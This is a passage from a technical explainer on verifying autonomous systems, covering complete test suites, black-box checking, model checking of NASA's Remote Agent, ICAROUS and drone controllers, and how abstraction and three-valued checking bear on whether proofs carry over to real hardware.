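| 3 | 24 | about 73 billion |

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, give the general cost in the worst case. If the reference model has n states and p inputs and the program has at most m states, the number of input steps is of the order of

n² · m · p<sup>m−n+1</sup>

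With n = 20, p = 10 and m = 20, the test takes 400 × 20 × 10 = 80,000 steps, or a little over two hours at ten steps per second. With m = 25, it takes 400 × 25 × 10<sup>6</sup> = 10 billion steps, which would take the same equipment about 32 years.

Computers have finite memory, so the number of states they can be in is always bounded. Peleska (2008) notes in a tutorial that a bound derived from the hardware is far too large to be useful. One kilobyte of memory can be in 2<sup>8192</sup> different states. He also mentions a typical hidden condition, a counter that overflows after long use.

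The useful bound therefore concerns the software's internals. The developer can establish it by reading the code and counting the variables that influence the mode. A tester who can only send reports and observe commands lacks this evidence, because a faulty program with more states could have passed all the same tests.

Vaandrager and Melse replace the bound with an assumption that may be easier to defend: every state of the program is within k inputs of a state that the sequences in P reach. They prove that the W-method's suites are also complete for programs that meet this assumption, some of which are much larger. The 21 tests for the drone detect every fault in programs with up to ten states, provided that every state is at most one input away from the state the program is in at the start, after *half* or after *lost*. For a 55-state model of an internet server with 13 inputs, setting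 k = 2 covers programs with up to 9,309 states.

Some methods with complete suites for a given number of states lack this wider coverage. SPYH, for example, produces five tests for a two-state turnstile that are guaranteed to detect any fault in programs with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse construct a faulty turnstile that passes all five tests. It has five states, each at most one input away from a known state. Even with the W-method, the new assumption is still about the program's internals. A program that overflows after 1,000 steps may lie far outside any class a tester could feasibly cover.

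The guarantee also depends on the tester knowing all possible inputs, on the program always reacting the same way to the same sequence, and on a reset that reliably returns it to its initial state. If the drone's software keeps an estimate of the battery's age after being switched off, switching it off and on isn't a reset. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that for some classes of system, the W-method and two related methods produce incomplete test suites unless the tester chooses the identifying sequences by a stricter criterion.

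### A train controller whose code is available

*Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) proposes using complete test suites when engineers have the code. Its example is an autonomous freight train's controller, which receives position estimates, obstacle warnings and permission to proceed, and commands the engine to accelerate, coast or brake.

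Positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, so the method first sorts the inputs into classes that the model treats alike. One class contains every situation in which the power is on, the track is clear, the destination is far away, the position estimate is reliable and the train is over the speed limit. With 28 classes, the controller can be treated as a machine with 28 inputs, three outputs and six states. A method related to the W-method then produces about 600 tests of at most four steps each, and the tester runs them with one concrete value from each class.

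This suite is complete if the program has no more states than the model and chooses its actions using the same conditions. Suppose the speed limit is 22 metres per second and the code mistakenly compares the speed with 23. A test at 25 would pass, and only a test between 22 and 23 would reveal the mistake. Eder and colleagues check both conditions by static analysis of the source code, which they say must be available for safety-critical systems anyway. Without the code, the tester would have to allow for additional states, each of which would multiply the number of tests by roughly 28. Two additional states would raise the number from 600 to about 470,000, and the tester still wouldn't know whether the program uses the same conditions as the model.

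They advise against complete suites for the whole train. The controller's tests take the shortest way to each state, so some contain jumps that a real train can't make. In one test, the train is accelerating far from its destination, and one step later it is almost there and still moving. This test is useful for checking how the controller handles a wrong position reading, but it doesn't simulate a realistic journey.

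Experts would instead prepare scenarios that follow the laws of motion and end with the train at rest. Software agents would run them in parallel, many in simulation and some on the real train. One agent would track which steps of the controller's model had been tested and assign tests for the rest. Others would simulate the surroundings or manipulate the sensors. Eder and colleagues suggest that the tests on the real train should exercise every step of the model used in normal operation. However, the proof covers only the software module.

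They left a detailed evaluation to future work. They also excluded neural networks and systems too complex to model comprehensively, and these exclusions cover many autonomous systems.

### Learning a model from the outside

Complete suites need a reference model, and the buyer of a closed drone may not have one. The buyer may have only a requirement, such as "a drone that has begun to land never flies on". Peled and colleagues devised black-box checking for acceptance tests by users in this position. The method constructs a model from the system's own responses and checks the requirement on that model:

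1. A learning algorithm sends input sequences to the system, records the outputs and constructs a machine that agrees with them. Dana Angluin published the underlying algorithm in 1987.
2. A model checker searches this machine for a violation of the requirement. If it finds one, the tester tries the same sequence on the real system. If the system violates the requirement too, the tester has found a fault. If it doesn't, the learning algorithm uses the difference to correct the machine.
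3. If the machine meets the requirement, the tester compares it with the system using the suites of Vasilevskii and Chow, first for the machine's own number of states, then for one more, and so on up to the bound. If a test reveals a difference, the learning algorithm corrects the machine and the process returns to step 2. If no difference appears, the system meets the requirement.

If the learning algorithm were run on the drone with the hidden fourth state, it would soon construct the three-state machine from the table. That machine meets the requirement, and the drone behaves as it predicts in all seven tests, so a tester who assumed the drone had at most three states would accept it. The suite for four states reveals the difference because it includes the sequence *lost, half, lost*, which makes a landing drone fly home.

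A tester also needs the bound on the number of states to check a requirement that something must eventually happen. To show that the drone never lands, the tester has to infer an infinite run from a finite one. Suppose the system has at most n states and goes through the same cycle of inputs n + 1 times without landing. It must have started two of these cycles in the same state, so it could repeat what it did between them for ever and never land. Without the bound, a drone that has hovered through 1,000 cycles might still land in the next.

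If the tester has no bound, Peled and colleagues suggest running the procedure for as long as time permits. For a safety property, if the search finds no violation, either the system is correct or the system and its shortest violation are both larger than a certain size, which depends on the time spent.

### The combination lock

Peled and colleagues also prove that no method of choosing inputs can avoid the exponential testing time in the worst case. Their proof uses the combination lock, a machine that Edward Moore described in 1956. In each of its states, one input leads to the next state and every other input sends the machine back to the start. The fault appears only in the last state.

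Suppose a lock has 13 states and ten inputs, and opens after one particular sequence of 12 inputs. There are 10<sup>12</sup> possible combinations. If a tester makes fewer than 10<sup>12</sup> inputs, sees nothing wrong and declares the system correct, at least one combination remains untried. A system with that combination would have responded in the same way to every input, so the tester would have declared it correct too. As Yannakakis (2006) explains in lecture slides, the tester must try every combination. At ten inputs per second, this takes more than 3,000 years. A model checker that has the lock's state diagram follows at most 130 steps.

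Peled and colleagues call these combination locks pathological. In almost all machines with randomly chosen outputs and next states, a test of manageable length will find an error if there is one. But programmers don't choose next states at random. A maintenance mode behind a six-digit code is a combination lock, and a routine that starts only after a rare series of sensor faults resembles one. Even for an average machine, a tester who finds no error must run the complete suite to be certain there is none, and the suite's length grows exponentially with the gap between the learned machine's size and the bound.

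Partial access reduces the work. *Grey-Box Checking* (2006) considers systems in which the tester knows only some of the components. If the tester can run each component separately, only the unknown ones need learning, and the size of the known part doesn't matter. If all the components have to run together, testing is harder, but knowing some of them still saves effort, and the saving grows exponentially with the size of the known part. For example, if the drone's developer wrote the battery management software and bought a closed navigation module, a tester with access to the battery software could concentrate on the navigation module.

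### Results on real controllers

Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, tested the method on 77 models of real software. Thirty of the models represent controllers from ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, and the rest represent Bluetooth devices and programs for the encryption protocols SSH and DTLS. The largest model has 3,966 states. Together, the models contain 310 known violations of safety properties.

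The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times with different random choices. Black-box checking found 304 of the 310 violations across all the repetitions, but only 278 in an average repetition. All the misses were in the ASML group, so an average repetition found about 150 of that group's 182 violations, or 82 per cent. That is closer to what a tester can expect from a single run than the 96 per cent the abstract reports for the group.

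Black-box checking often found a violation after learning only a small part of the system. When it found one, the learned machine had 17 states on average, compared with 210 in the full model. For the controller with 3,966 states, machines with about 14 states were enough to detect violations of five of its 17 properties. On the systems that the learning algorithm could reconstruct completely, checking the intermediate machines took on average 3 per cent of the queries needed to learn the whole model first. Black-box checking found all of a selection of 48 violations, while a conventional test generator that worked only from the requirements found 32 with ten times as many queries.

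The results are less encouraging for a tester who wants to show that a system is correct. Black-box checking found violations in 65 models, but the learning algorithm completely reconstructed only 32 of these. Even that figure depends on already having a model of the system, which a real tester wouldn't have. The testing tool could have generated tests forever, so the researchers stopped it as soon as the learned machine matched that model. Vaandrager writes in *Model Learning* that nobody can be sure a learned model is correct without assuming a bound on the number of states, because a testing tool can pose only finitely many queries. Pellen and colleagues say such a bound is typically unrealistic.

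They also ran everything in simulation. An earlier team had taken two days to learn a model from a real SSH program, with about half of that time spent testing the final model, while learning from the simulated version takes about 40 seconds. The researchers estimate that their experiments would have taken decades on real implementations. Simulation is a sensible choice for comparing methods, but the models came from earlier learning projects, so the collection is missing systems that nobody had managed to learn. If an earlier project overlooked a hidden state in an SSH program, the simulation lacks it too.

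Some of the systems Pellen and colleagues studied accept up to 200 different inputs, which limits complete test suites of the kind Vaandrager and Melse describe to k = 2. Pellen and colleagues found these suites ineffective for such systems and left them out of the final experiments. They name data, timing and nondeterminism as the main challenges for learning algorithms. A drone in flight involves all three: its battery level and position are data, it has deadlines to meet, and the same command can have different results in different winds. A tester would have a better chance with the autonomy software on a bench, where they can control the inputs and reset the software without flying the drone back to the depot.

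For the ASML controllers, researchers could prove that the learned models were correct, because the engineers had generated the code from known state machines.

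## What was proved about real autonomous systems, and what was left out

Engineers write most autonomy software by hand instead of generating it from state machines, so anyone checking it must either turn the program into a model or find a way to check the program directly.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let an AI program control a spacecraft in operation for the first time. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had jointly developed the program, called the Remote Agent, which controlled the probe Deep Space 1. Its planner turned goals, such as taking a picture of an asteroid, into sequences of tasks, and its executive carried them out by sending commands to the spacecraft's systems. A diagnosis module called Livingstone compared the spacecraft's state with a model of the spacecraft, detected failures and suggested remedies.

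About two years before the flight, verification specialists at Ames used SPIN to check the core services of the executive. They had the Lisp source code and translated it by hand, as Pecheur (2000) describes in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*. SPIN found five errors in how concurrent tasks interacted. The developers considered four of them important and thought ordinary testing would have missed them.

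The first models were too detailed for SPIN to search. Producing a manageable one took about six weeks of work, while the verification took less than a week. According to Pecheur, the developers would have found the modelling much easier because they knew the program, but would have struggled to learn SPIN and to shrink the model to a workable size.

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999, after a year of extensive testing. A few hours later, the operators had to stop it because its executive had deadlocked. The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when two concurrent tasks act in a particular order. That order had never occurred in testing. The operators restarted the Remote Agent two days later, and it achieved all its objectives.

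The delivery drone could have a similar fault. Suppose one task checks the battery, finds the charge still above 45 per cent, and goes to sleep until a second task signals that it has fallen. If the signal comes after the check but before the first task is asleep, the first task misses it and sleeps on. If the second task then waits for a reply, neither will ever continue, and the drone won't turn for home. The gap between the check and sleep may last a few microseconds, so a test will almost never hit it. A model checker tries the signal at every possible point, including in that gap.

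After the deadlock, the Ames group spent a weekend finding out whether model checking could have caught it. One team selected suspicious sections of the code. Another rebuilt the structure of two tasks as a two-page Java program and used Java PathFinder to translate it for SPIN. The hardest part was understanding the Lisp code. Writing the Java program then took three hours, and the model reproduced the deadlock. The error was identical to one of the five that SPIN had found two years earlier in another part of the executive.

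The earlier analysis had found this kind of error in the code it modeled, and the developers had fixed it there. But the analysis hadn't covered the code that failed in flight, where the same error remained. The weekend experiment also had an advantage over any analysis before the flight, because the team knew there was a deadlock and could look for code that might cause it. Before the flight, nobody would have known which two tasks to pick.

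Checking the planner and Livingstone required less translation because both use models that engineers write in a logical notation. The Ames researchers translated a small planner model of a robot for three model checkers and found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV, which uses decision diagrams, took 0.05 seconds, while SPIN and a similar tool took about 30 seconds. The researchers also worked with Carnegie Mellon University to build an automatic translator from Livingstone models to SMV. Engineers at the Kennedy Space Center could use it to check their model of a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars without writing SMV code.

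These checks cover the engineers' model of the spacecraft or the plant, but not the program that reasons from it. Pecheur points out that a planner with a correct model can still fail to find a plan that exists, and a diagnosis program may not have enough sensor data to identify a fault. He considers it over-optimistic to treat model checking as proof that a design is correct, because the model may not reflect the design.

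### Checking the program without translating it

A group at the University of Liverpool avoids the translation by running the model checker on the decision-making program itself. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) starts from a design in which conventional control software flies the aircraft or moves the robot, and a separate program, the rational agent, makes the high-level choices. The agent consists of what are metaphorically called beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in a database, such as "the fuel level is 200 litres", and a plan is a rule specifying what the program does if a certain event occurs while certain beliefs and goals are present.

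The agent rarely uses exact sensor values. For example, the control software might signal that the battery has fallen below a threshold, but the agent doesn't need the voltage. Its choices therefore form a discrete set that a computer can search, even though the physical system it controls has infinitely many states.

The group writes its agents in Gwendolen, a language built on Java, and checks them with Agent JPF, which runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine. The checker tries both possibilities whenever a piece of information might or might not arrive, so the researchers don't need a model of the weather, the terrain or the sensors.

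The guarantee covers the agent's choices but not their effects. In one example, a robot searches for survivors after an earthquake. The researchers proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. This remains true even if its sensors miss a survivor under the rubble. In another example, they couldn't prove that a satellite always stays on its path, but they proved that when the agent notices a deviation, it forms the intention to return. When they tried to prove that the satellite always gets back, they found several errors, including one that could make it try to move to two places at once.

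For the delivery drone, this method could show that the autonomy software never chooses a route that, according to its own information, crosses the no-fly zone. It couldn't show that the drone stays out of the zone, because the drone's estimate of its position may be wrong.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the limited guarantee by comparing the agent to a pilot. When regulators certify an aircraft, they usually assume that a properly informed pilot will try to keep it safe, and they don't investigate the pilot's intentions. An engineer can examine every choice an agent makes, which is a real advantage. But the comparison is too favourable to the agent, because an experienced pilot may distrust an implausible instrument reading, whereas an agent will do so only if somebody has written a plan for it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that the accuracy of the agent's beliefs needs a separate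 analysis.

### Twenty-three properties of an unmanned aircraft

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, applied the method to an unmanned aircraft that existed only in a flight simulator. They had complete access to its agent, called the Executive, because they wrote it themselves. The Executive decides when to taxi, take off, divert and land. It queries seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel gauge, the route planner and a sensor that detects other aircraft. The fixed order keeps the number of states down.

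The researchers formulated 23 properties. Eight came from the British Rules of the Air and 15 from interviews with experts about airmanship, which covers things a competent pilot does without a written rule, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. One of the formulas, in the notation used for the drone, is

G(B intruder implies F B emergencyAvoid)

where B means "the Executive believes". In words: whenever the Executive believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it will later believe that it has switched to emergency avoidance.

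This formula represents three rules, one of which requires two aircraft that approach head-on to turn right, but it doesn't mention turning right. The Executive only switches to emergency avoidance. The turn is calculated by the route planner, which the model checker didn't examine. Next to the properties, Webster and colleagues state that they assume the sensors report every intruder, the planner finds safe routes, and the flight control system follows them. As with the drone's landing property, F sets no deadline, so the formula would allow the Executive to react too late.

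The most useful result came from checking the property that the Executive eventually deletes each fuel reading. The model checker found a violation after 28 states, in 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The Executive received a reading at three points in its mission but deleted it at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route that needed more fuel than the aircraft had. Simulated flights hadn't revealed the error because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel. Once the researchers added the missing deletion, the checker confirmed the property after 365 states, in just under two hours.

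The second check took two hours, which is a long time for 365 states. The network protocol check described earlier covered over a million times as many states in not much more time, although on a much larger machine. Agent JPF took longer per state mainly because it runs the actual program between one branching point and the next. It executed about 1.7 billion Java instructions in the second check, or roughly 4.6 million per state. The researchers avoided the weeks of translation that the Ames group needed, but each check took far more computing.

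To check the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet away from others, Webster and colleagues built a second environment with positions, headings and speeds, because an unrestricted environment contains no distances. They also reduced the Executive to the plans it needs to avoid another aircraft. A single intruder approached head-on at the same altitude. The model checker tried sensor ranges from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in one-metre steps, and the Executive kept the aircraft at least 500 feet from the intruder in all 1,001 cases.

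They then compared the model with the flight simulator. At the longest sensor range, the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. The model had assumed that aircraft change direction instantly. When the researchers added a realistic turning rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model's distance fell to 929 feet. All these distances satisfy the rule, but the model overestimated the distance both times. In a closer encounter, an error of 309 feet, or even the remaining 109, could have hidden a violation.

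A more detailed environment can also make a check less thorough. If the detection sensor sends one bit ("intruder" or "no intruder"), the checker can cover everything the Executive could receive from it by trying both values. In an environment with explicit flight paths, the intruder may never come close enough to trigger the sensor, and then the checker never examines the Executive's reaction. Webster and colleagues recommend using several environments with different levels of detail.

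### Proofs about continuous motion

Trying 1,001 sensor ranges leaves out the values in between, as well as other speeds and angles. A hybrid-systems proof covers them all because it works with formulas instead of individual states, using a model that combines discrete decisions with differential equations for motion. Platzer and Clarke, whose work Webster and colleagues discuss, used this approach for a manoeuvre in which two aircraft avoid each other by flying around a common circle. They proved that the manoeuvre never leads to a collision if both aircraft carry it out.

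In 2015, Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues applied the approach to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for large aircraft. ACAS X takes its advice to pilots, such as "climb", from large tables that its developers calculate in advance. The researchers identified the geometric situations in which a given piece of advice is safe, and proved that it is safe there under explicit assumptions about how the aircraft move. They then compared these situations with the advice that a version of the real system gave.

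A simplified example shows what such a proof has to establish. Two aircraft are 16,500 feet apart at the same altitude, flying towards each other at a combined 800 feet per second. Suppose a near collision means being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. After 20 seconds, the aircraft are 500 feet apart horizontally. One pilot receives the advice to climb, reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared until the aircraft climbs at 25 feet per second. By the time the horizontal distance is down to 500 feet, the aircraft has gained

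½ × 25 × 3.125 + 25 × 11.875 ≈ 336 feet

so the advice is safe if the other aircraft stays level. If the other aircraft climbs at 20 feet per second from the beginning, it will have gained 400 feet. The vertical distance is then only 64 feet, and the same advice leads to a near collision. A general proof replaces these numbers with variables and finds the condition under which the vertical distance is large enough the whole time the horizontal distance is small.

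Jeannin and colleagues found situations in which the advice from ACAS X conflicted with their theorem. The developers could then investigate each specific conflict before the system entered service. The theorem applies only to aircraft that move as its assumptions describe. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, researchers have compressed the tables into neural networks, which need different methods of proof.

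### Five model checkers and one inspection drone

The study closest to the delivery drone is *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, by Dinh and Holvoet of KU Leuven in Belgium. They compared five model checkers on a drone that inspects pylons. The drone's decision software, which came from a research project and runs on a commercial DJI Matrice 100, is essentially a large table. Sixteen variables describe the situation, including the battery status, the drone's location and whether the communication link is stable, degraded or lost. For each of the 221,184 combinations of values, the table lists which of 17 actions the drone should carry out. The researchers had access to this table and compressed it into one logical condition per action.

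The goal was to prove four properties of the drone. It must always land in one of its landing zones, never fly without permission, and notify its operator of problems such as a low battery, and it should complete the inspection under normal circumstances.

At first, the model put no restrictions on the environment. Every variable could take any value at any step, so a drone on the ground could be in the air a moment later without having taken off. The model checkers found violations. The researchers studied each counterexample, added an assumption that ruled it out, and repeated the check until the property held. They ended up assuming, among other things, that the drone changes location only while flying, that it will eventually be in the air if it keeps trying to take off, and that nobody withdraws permission once the operator has given it.

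This is a practical way to find out what a proof depends on, but model checking can't show whether an assumption is realistic. One assumption on the list is that the communication link never fails completely, since a drone can't notify anyone without a working link. But a link failure is one of the situations in which an operator would most want a guarantee.

The tools had 20 minutes for each property. The table shows how many seconds they needed to confirm the properties once all the assumptions were in place, both for the full table and for a simplified version with three of the four properties:

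| Model checker | Method | 64 combinations | 221,184 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProB | individual states | 1.6 to 31.3 | no result |
| SPIN | individual states | 0.5 (one property only) | no result |
| TLC | individual states | 1.1 to 1.4 | no result |
| Alloy | bounded, 50 steps | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| NuSMV | decision diagrams | about 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.6 |

Only NuSMV gave a full proof for the real drone, since a violation that takes more than 50 steps would escape Alloy.

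Dinh and Holvoet attribute the failures of the other three to state explosion. The model has at most 221,184 states, which is few compared with the searches described earlier, but almost any state can follow any other, so there are up to 221,184 × 221,184, or about 49 billion, steps between states. A checker that follows steps one at a time has to work through all of these. A decision diagram needs almost no space to record that any state can follow any other, because this places no condition on any bit.

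That doesn't explain why SPIN failed to confirm two of the three properties for the version with only 64 combinations. A likely reason is that SPIN had to build an automaton from each property together with all its assumptions, and such automata can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Someone with more experience of SPIN might have written some of the assumptions into the rules of the model instead. Dinh and Holvoet don't claim that their models are the best possible, and they warn against generalising from a single case. The comparison still shows how much the choice of tool can matter, since a developer who had tried only SPIN might have concluded that model checking couldn't handle this drone.

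The proof assumes that the drone always measures its 16 variables correctly. It also treats each action as a single unit, so the model leaves out the software that plans and controls the drone's movements.

### Three components of ICAROUS

NASA's ICAROUS is prototype software for unmanned aircraft that keeps them apart from other traffic and out of forbidden areas. Each function is a separate module, and a module called Cognition decides which of them takes priority. Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, used SPIN to find out why part of Cognition wasn't working as expected. They work at NASA and had the source code, which is in C++ with a simulation environment in Python. They translated the code into a model function by function and kept most of the names, so that others could compare the two.

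Their model contains Cognition, the Guidance module that follows the flight plan, and the simulation program that runs both. The flight plan has a fixed length of six. The model leaves out the aircraft's position and instead has the aircraft take one to three time steps to reach the next waypoint. SPIN tries each possibility.

Cognition manages the phases of a flight with small programs called handlers. There is one for take-off, one for starting the flight plan and one for landing, and each has an opening, a main and a closing stage. Only one handler runs at a time, and landing has the highest priority. Humphrey and Muñoz went through four versions of the model:

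1. In the first version, the flight never got past take-off. The flight-plan handler was waiting for the mission status to change to "flight", and nothing ever changed it. SPIN returned an infinite run in which Guidance and Cognition kept taking turns without any progress.
2. In the second version, the handler for starting the flight plan repeated all its stages again and again and sent the same plan each time. The researchers wrote a property requiring it to send the plan exactly once, and SPIN returned a counterexample.
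3. In the third version, the landing handler interrupted the flight-plan handler, and Cognition marked the latter as finished without running its closing stage.
4. The fourth version satisfied the properties that had failed before.

Humphrey and Muñoz noticed several of these problems by running the model and reading its output, then used SPIN's counterexamples to help find the causes. They made the repairs in the model, so the proof would apply to ICAROUS itself only if its developers made the same changes to the C++ code.

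The model leaves out other aircraft and forbidden areas. ICAROUS handles both with algorithms that NASA had already verified separately, but the SPIN model can't show whether Cognition reacts correctly when one of these algorithms sends a warning during a landing. The delivery drone would depend on that kind of coordination to stay out of its no-fly zone. Humphrey and Muñoz deliberately chose a small model as a foundation they could extend.

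The fixed flight plan is a smaller gap. They argue that the logic doesn't change with the length of the plan, which is plausible for a simple sequence of waypoints. But they base this on reading the code and didn't check it with SPIN. Pecheur warns that a property can be true of a system with four components and false of one with five.

### Which parts were within reach

The model-checking studies succeeded where software chose between a few actions based on a few discrete signals. The Leuven drone's decision program receives a signal that the battery is low, and the Executive receives one that an intruder is near, but neither has to interpret a camera image or calculate a turn. When Webster and colleagues needed actual distances, they had to restrict the check to one intruder on one course. Jeannin and colleagues covered continuous motion, but their proof took expert work and concerned the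 geometry of an encounter between two aircraft.

The researchers also had access to the software. Some had written it themselves, and others worked for the organisation that owned it, so none of them had to infer a closed product's decision rules from its behaviour. Even so, the Ames group found it harder to understand the Lisp code than to reproduce the deadlock.

The developer of the delivery drone could probably use the same method to check the drone's four modes and the rules for switching between them. The model would be smaller than the Leuven table, and a tool such as NuSMV might need only seconds to check it. The model would not include the satellite receiver, the battery gauge or the flight controller.

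## Why the model must cover every behaviour

The drone's flight controller turns commands into movement. Leaving it out of the model means assuming that it obeys, so that the drone lands whenever the autonomy software commands it to. The omission may be harmless, or it may mean that the proof does not apply to the real drone, and an exact condition determines which.

### When a proof carries over

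Let R be the real system, described by states and steps in the same way as the model M. M simulates R if engineers can pair real states with model states so that:

1. Every initial state of R has a partner among the initial states of M.
2. Partners have the same labels, at least for the statements that appear in the property.
3. If r and m are partners and the real system can step from r to r′, the model can step from m to some partner of r′.

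Take any run of the real system. Its first state has a partner in the model, and by the third condition the model can follow every later step. The model therefore has a run with the same labels. If all the model's runs satisfy the property, this one does, and so does the real run:

M ⊨ P ⇒ R ⊨ P

*Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) gives this result for a logic whose formulas are about all runs. According to *An efficient simulation algorithm based on abstract interpretation* (2007), it also applies to linear temporal logic, the notation used for the drone. The result doesn't apply to a claim that some run exists, such as "the drone can reach the customer", because the model may contain a run that the real drone lacks.

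The three conditions require the model to match every step of the real system, but they allow engineers to pair any number of real states with a single model state, so the model can leave out much of the system's detail. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues likewise write that a precise description needn't capture every detail of the implementation. In *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994), Clarke, Grumberg and Long checked a circuit design with more than 10<sup>1300</sup> states by constructing a small model directly from the program, without building the full one.

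A model that allows all real behaviours, and possibly some that can't occur, is an over-approximation. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues build one by sorting the real states into groups. The model may step from group A to group B if at least one state in A can step to at least one state in B. Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow form one group, "go", the model can stay in "go" for ever, because the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go". The property "the light is red again and again" then fails in the model, although it is true of the light. In lecture slides that use the same example, Gordon adds the property "again and again, the light is a colour other than red". The model satisfies this property, so the light must too.

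The drone's grid is also a grouping, since each square stands for every point inside it. By the rule above, the earlier model is missing some steps. It lets the wind push a waiting drone in one of four directions, but a drone near the corner of its square can end up in a diagonally adjacent square. The engineers therefore have to allow eight directions. A drone that holds its position without reception then has up to 36 possible next states instead of 20, but the model still has 84,000 states in total. The corrected route, which stays two squares from the no-fly zone, also passes the new check.

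The coarse model described earlier can safely leave out the battery level because it lets the drone run out of charge at any moment. If the engineers instead assumed that the battery is always full, the model would omit every run that ends in an emergency. Both models have the same number of states, and the model checker will accept either.

However, R is itself a mathematical description. For a program, the rules of the programming language define R, and engineers can prove the third condition. For a drone in the wind, nobody has a definitive R, so the claim that the model covers every behaviour rests on measurement and judgement.

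### The drone with an undocumented mode

In this example, the developer bought the flight controller as a closed module. The model checker has confirmed that a drone following the corrected rules never enters the no-fly zone. The route runs east from the depot in column 2 to column 3, then turns north. If the drone loses reception, it lands at once.

The module has a mode that its manual doesn't mention. When it loses its positioning signal, the module ignores other commands and holds the last heading until the signal returns. Its programmers may have had a good reason, such as getting a drone past a tall building that blocks the signal.

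One day the drone loses reception as it arrives in column 3, just before the turn. The autonomy commands a landing, but the module keeps flying east, and two steps later the drone is in column 5, inside the zone. In the model, every step from the state in column 3 leads to the ground, so the real step to column 4 in the air has no match. The theorem about M is still true, but the simulation has failed, and the model checker's output could not have revealed this. Test flights might have missed it too, because the same mode carries the drone harmlessly north if reception fails on the northbound leg.

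When a module's behaviour is unknown, the developer's cautious choice is to let it do anything in the model. Whenever reception is lost, the model now allows the drone to move one square in any direction, climb, descend or stay where it is, for as long as the loss lasts. This covers the hidden mode and any other that the supplier may have added. A proof based on this model would be sound, but the model checker finds a run in which the drone flies east into the zone, so the proof fails. The landing property fails too, because the model allows the drone to stay in the air until the battery is empty.

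Even this model assumes that the module works correctly while reception is available. If the module can do anything at any time, the drone can fly from the depot into the zone in four steps, and no choice of route prevents this.

Probabilistic guarantees weaken in a similar way. Suppose the probability of keeping reception at each step is 0.99 and a delivery takes 20 steps. In the worst case, the module makes every flight that loses reception fail, so the developer can guarantee success only with probability 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.82, which is below the 0.95 that the specification requires.

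Automatic refinement, which removes false alarms from coarse models, doesn't help when a module is closed. Clarke and colleagues describe a method by Robert Kurshan that lets less relevant variables take arbitrary values and restores them only when a false alarm requires it. Their own method groups values more finely. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables, which two versions of a standard model checker couldn't handle, it simplified 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error. But both methods need the full design to recognise a false alarm, and the tool can't replay a counterexample on a closed module.

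The developer could instead rely on the supplier's description. If the manual states that the module descends when it loses reception, the engineers can add that behaviour to the model and the proof succeeds. The guarantee is then only as reliable as the manual. In this example the manual is incomplete, so the engineers end up with the same false guarantee as before.

A useful middle course is to give the proof a limit on what the module can do, which can be quite loose. Suppose an independent timer forces the drone down within two steps of losing reception, and the drone can't cross more than one square per step. Then the engineers can assume the module might do anything during those two steps, and send the drone straight north from the depot, along column 2. It starts three squares from the zone, so it can get no further than column 4. This proof covers the hidden mode even if nobody knows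 it exists, but someone has to establish that the timer works and that the module can't override it.

### When the answer is "unknown"

Letting the module do anything has a drawback: the model checker reports a violation without saying whether the fault lies in the developer's own design or in the part nobody has described. Three-valued model checking separates the two. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (1999), allow each basic statement in a state to be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks the model twice:

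- The pessimistic check treats every unknown statement as false. If the property still comes out true, it is true of the complete system.
- The optimistic check treats every unknown statement as true. If the property still comes out false, it is false of the complete system.
- Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

Once the drone loses reception, whether "the drone is outside the zone" is true becomes unknown. The pessimistic check of the no-fly property fails and the optimistic one succeeds, so the answer is "unknown". If an engineer had drawn the route through column 5, even the optimistic check would fail, and the developer would know that the route itself was wrong. The property "whenever positioning is lost, the autonomy commands a landing" passes both checks because it concerns only the developer's own software.

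Marking facts in a model as unknown adds little computation. Bruns and Godefroid's algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the model and the length of the formula, as the ordinary algorithm does. A single state in which everything is unknown can also stand for all the states that nobody has explored. According to *Automatic Abstraction*, tools can build three-valued models with the same amount of computation as ordinary over-approximations, and the counterexamples are as reliable as proofs.

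The method can return "unknown" even when the answer is certain. "The drone is in the zone or it isn't" is true of every possible drone, but if the drone's position is unknown, the algorithm treats each half of the sentence as unknown and returns "unknown" for the whole. *Generalized Model Checking* (2000) introduces a stricter reading, in which the answer is "unknown" only if one way of filling in the missing parts satisfies the property and another violates it. The drone's no-fly property is still unknown under that reading, because a module that lands the drone satisfies it and one that holds its heading doesn't.

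*Modeling, refining and analyzing Incomplete Büchi Automata* (2016) applies the same three answers to designs with parts that engineers haven't finished. "Maybe" is temporary there, because the designers will eventually write the missing part. *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models* (2017) tries to make the answer more informative by adding a proof of why the property succeeds under the optimistic reading. In its example, the result is "maybe" because one statement is undecided in two states. From a report of this kind, the drone's developer would learn to ask the supplier where the drone can go between losing reception and touching the ground, which the analysis can't determine.

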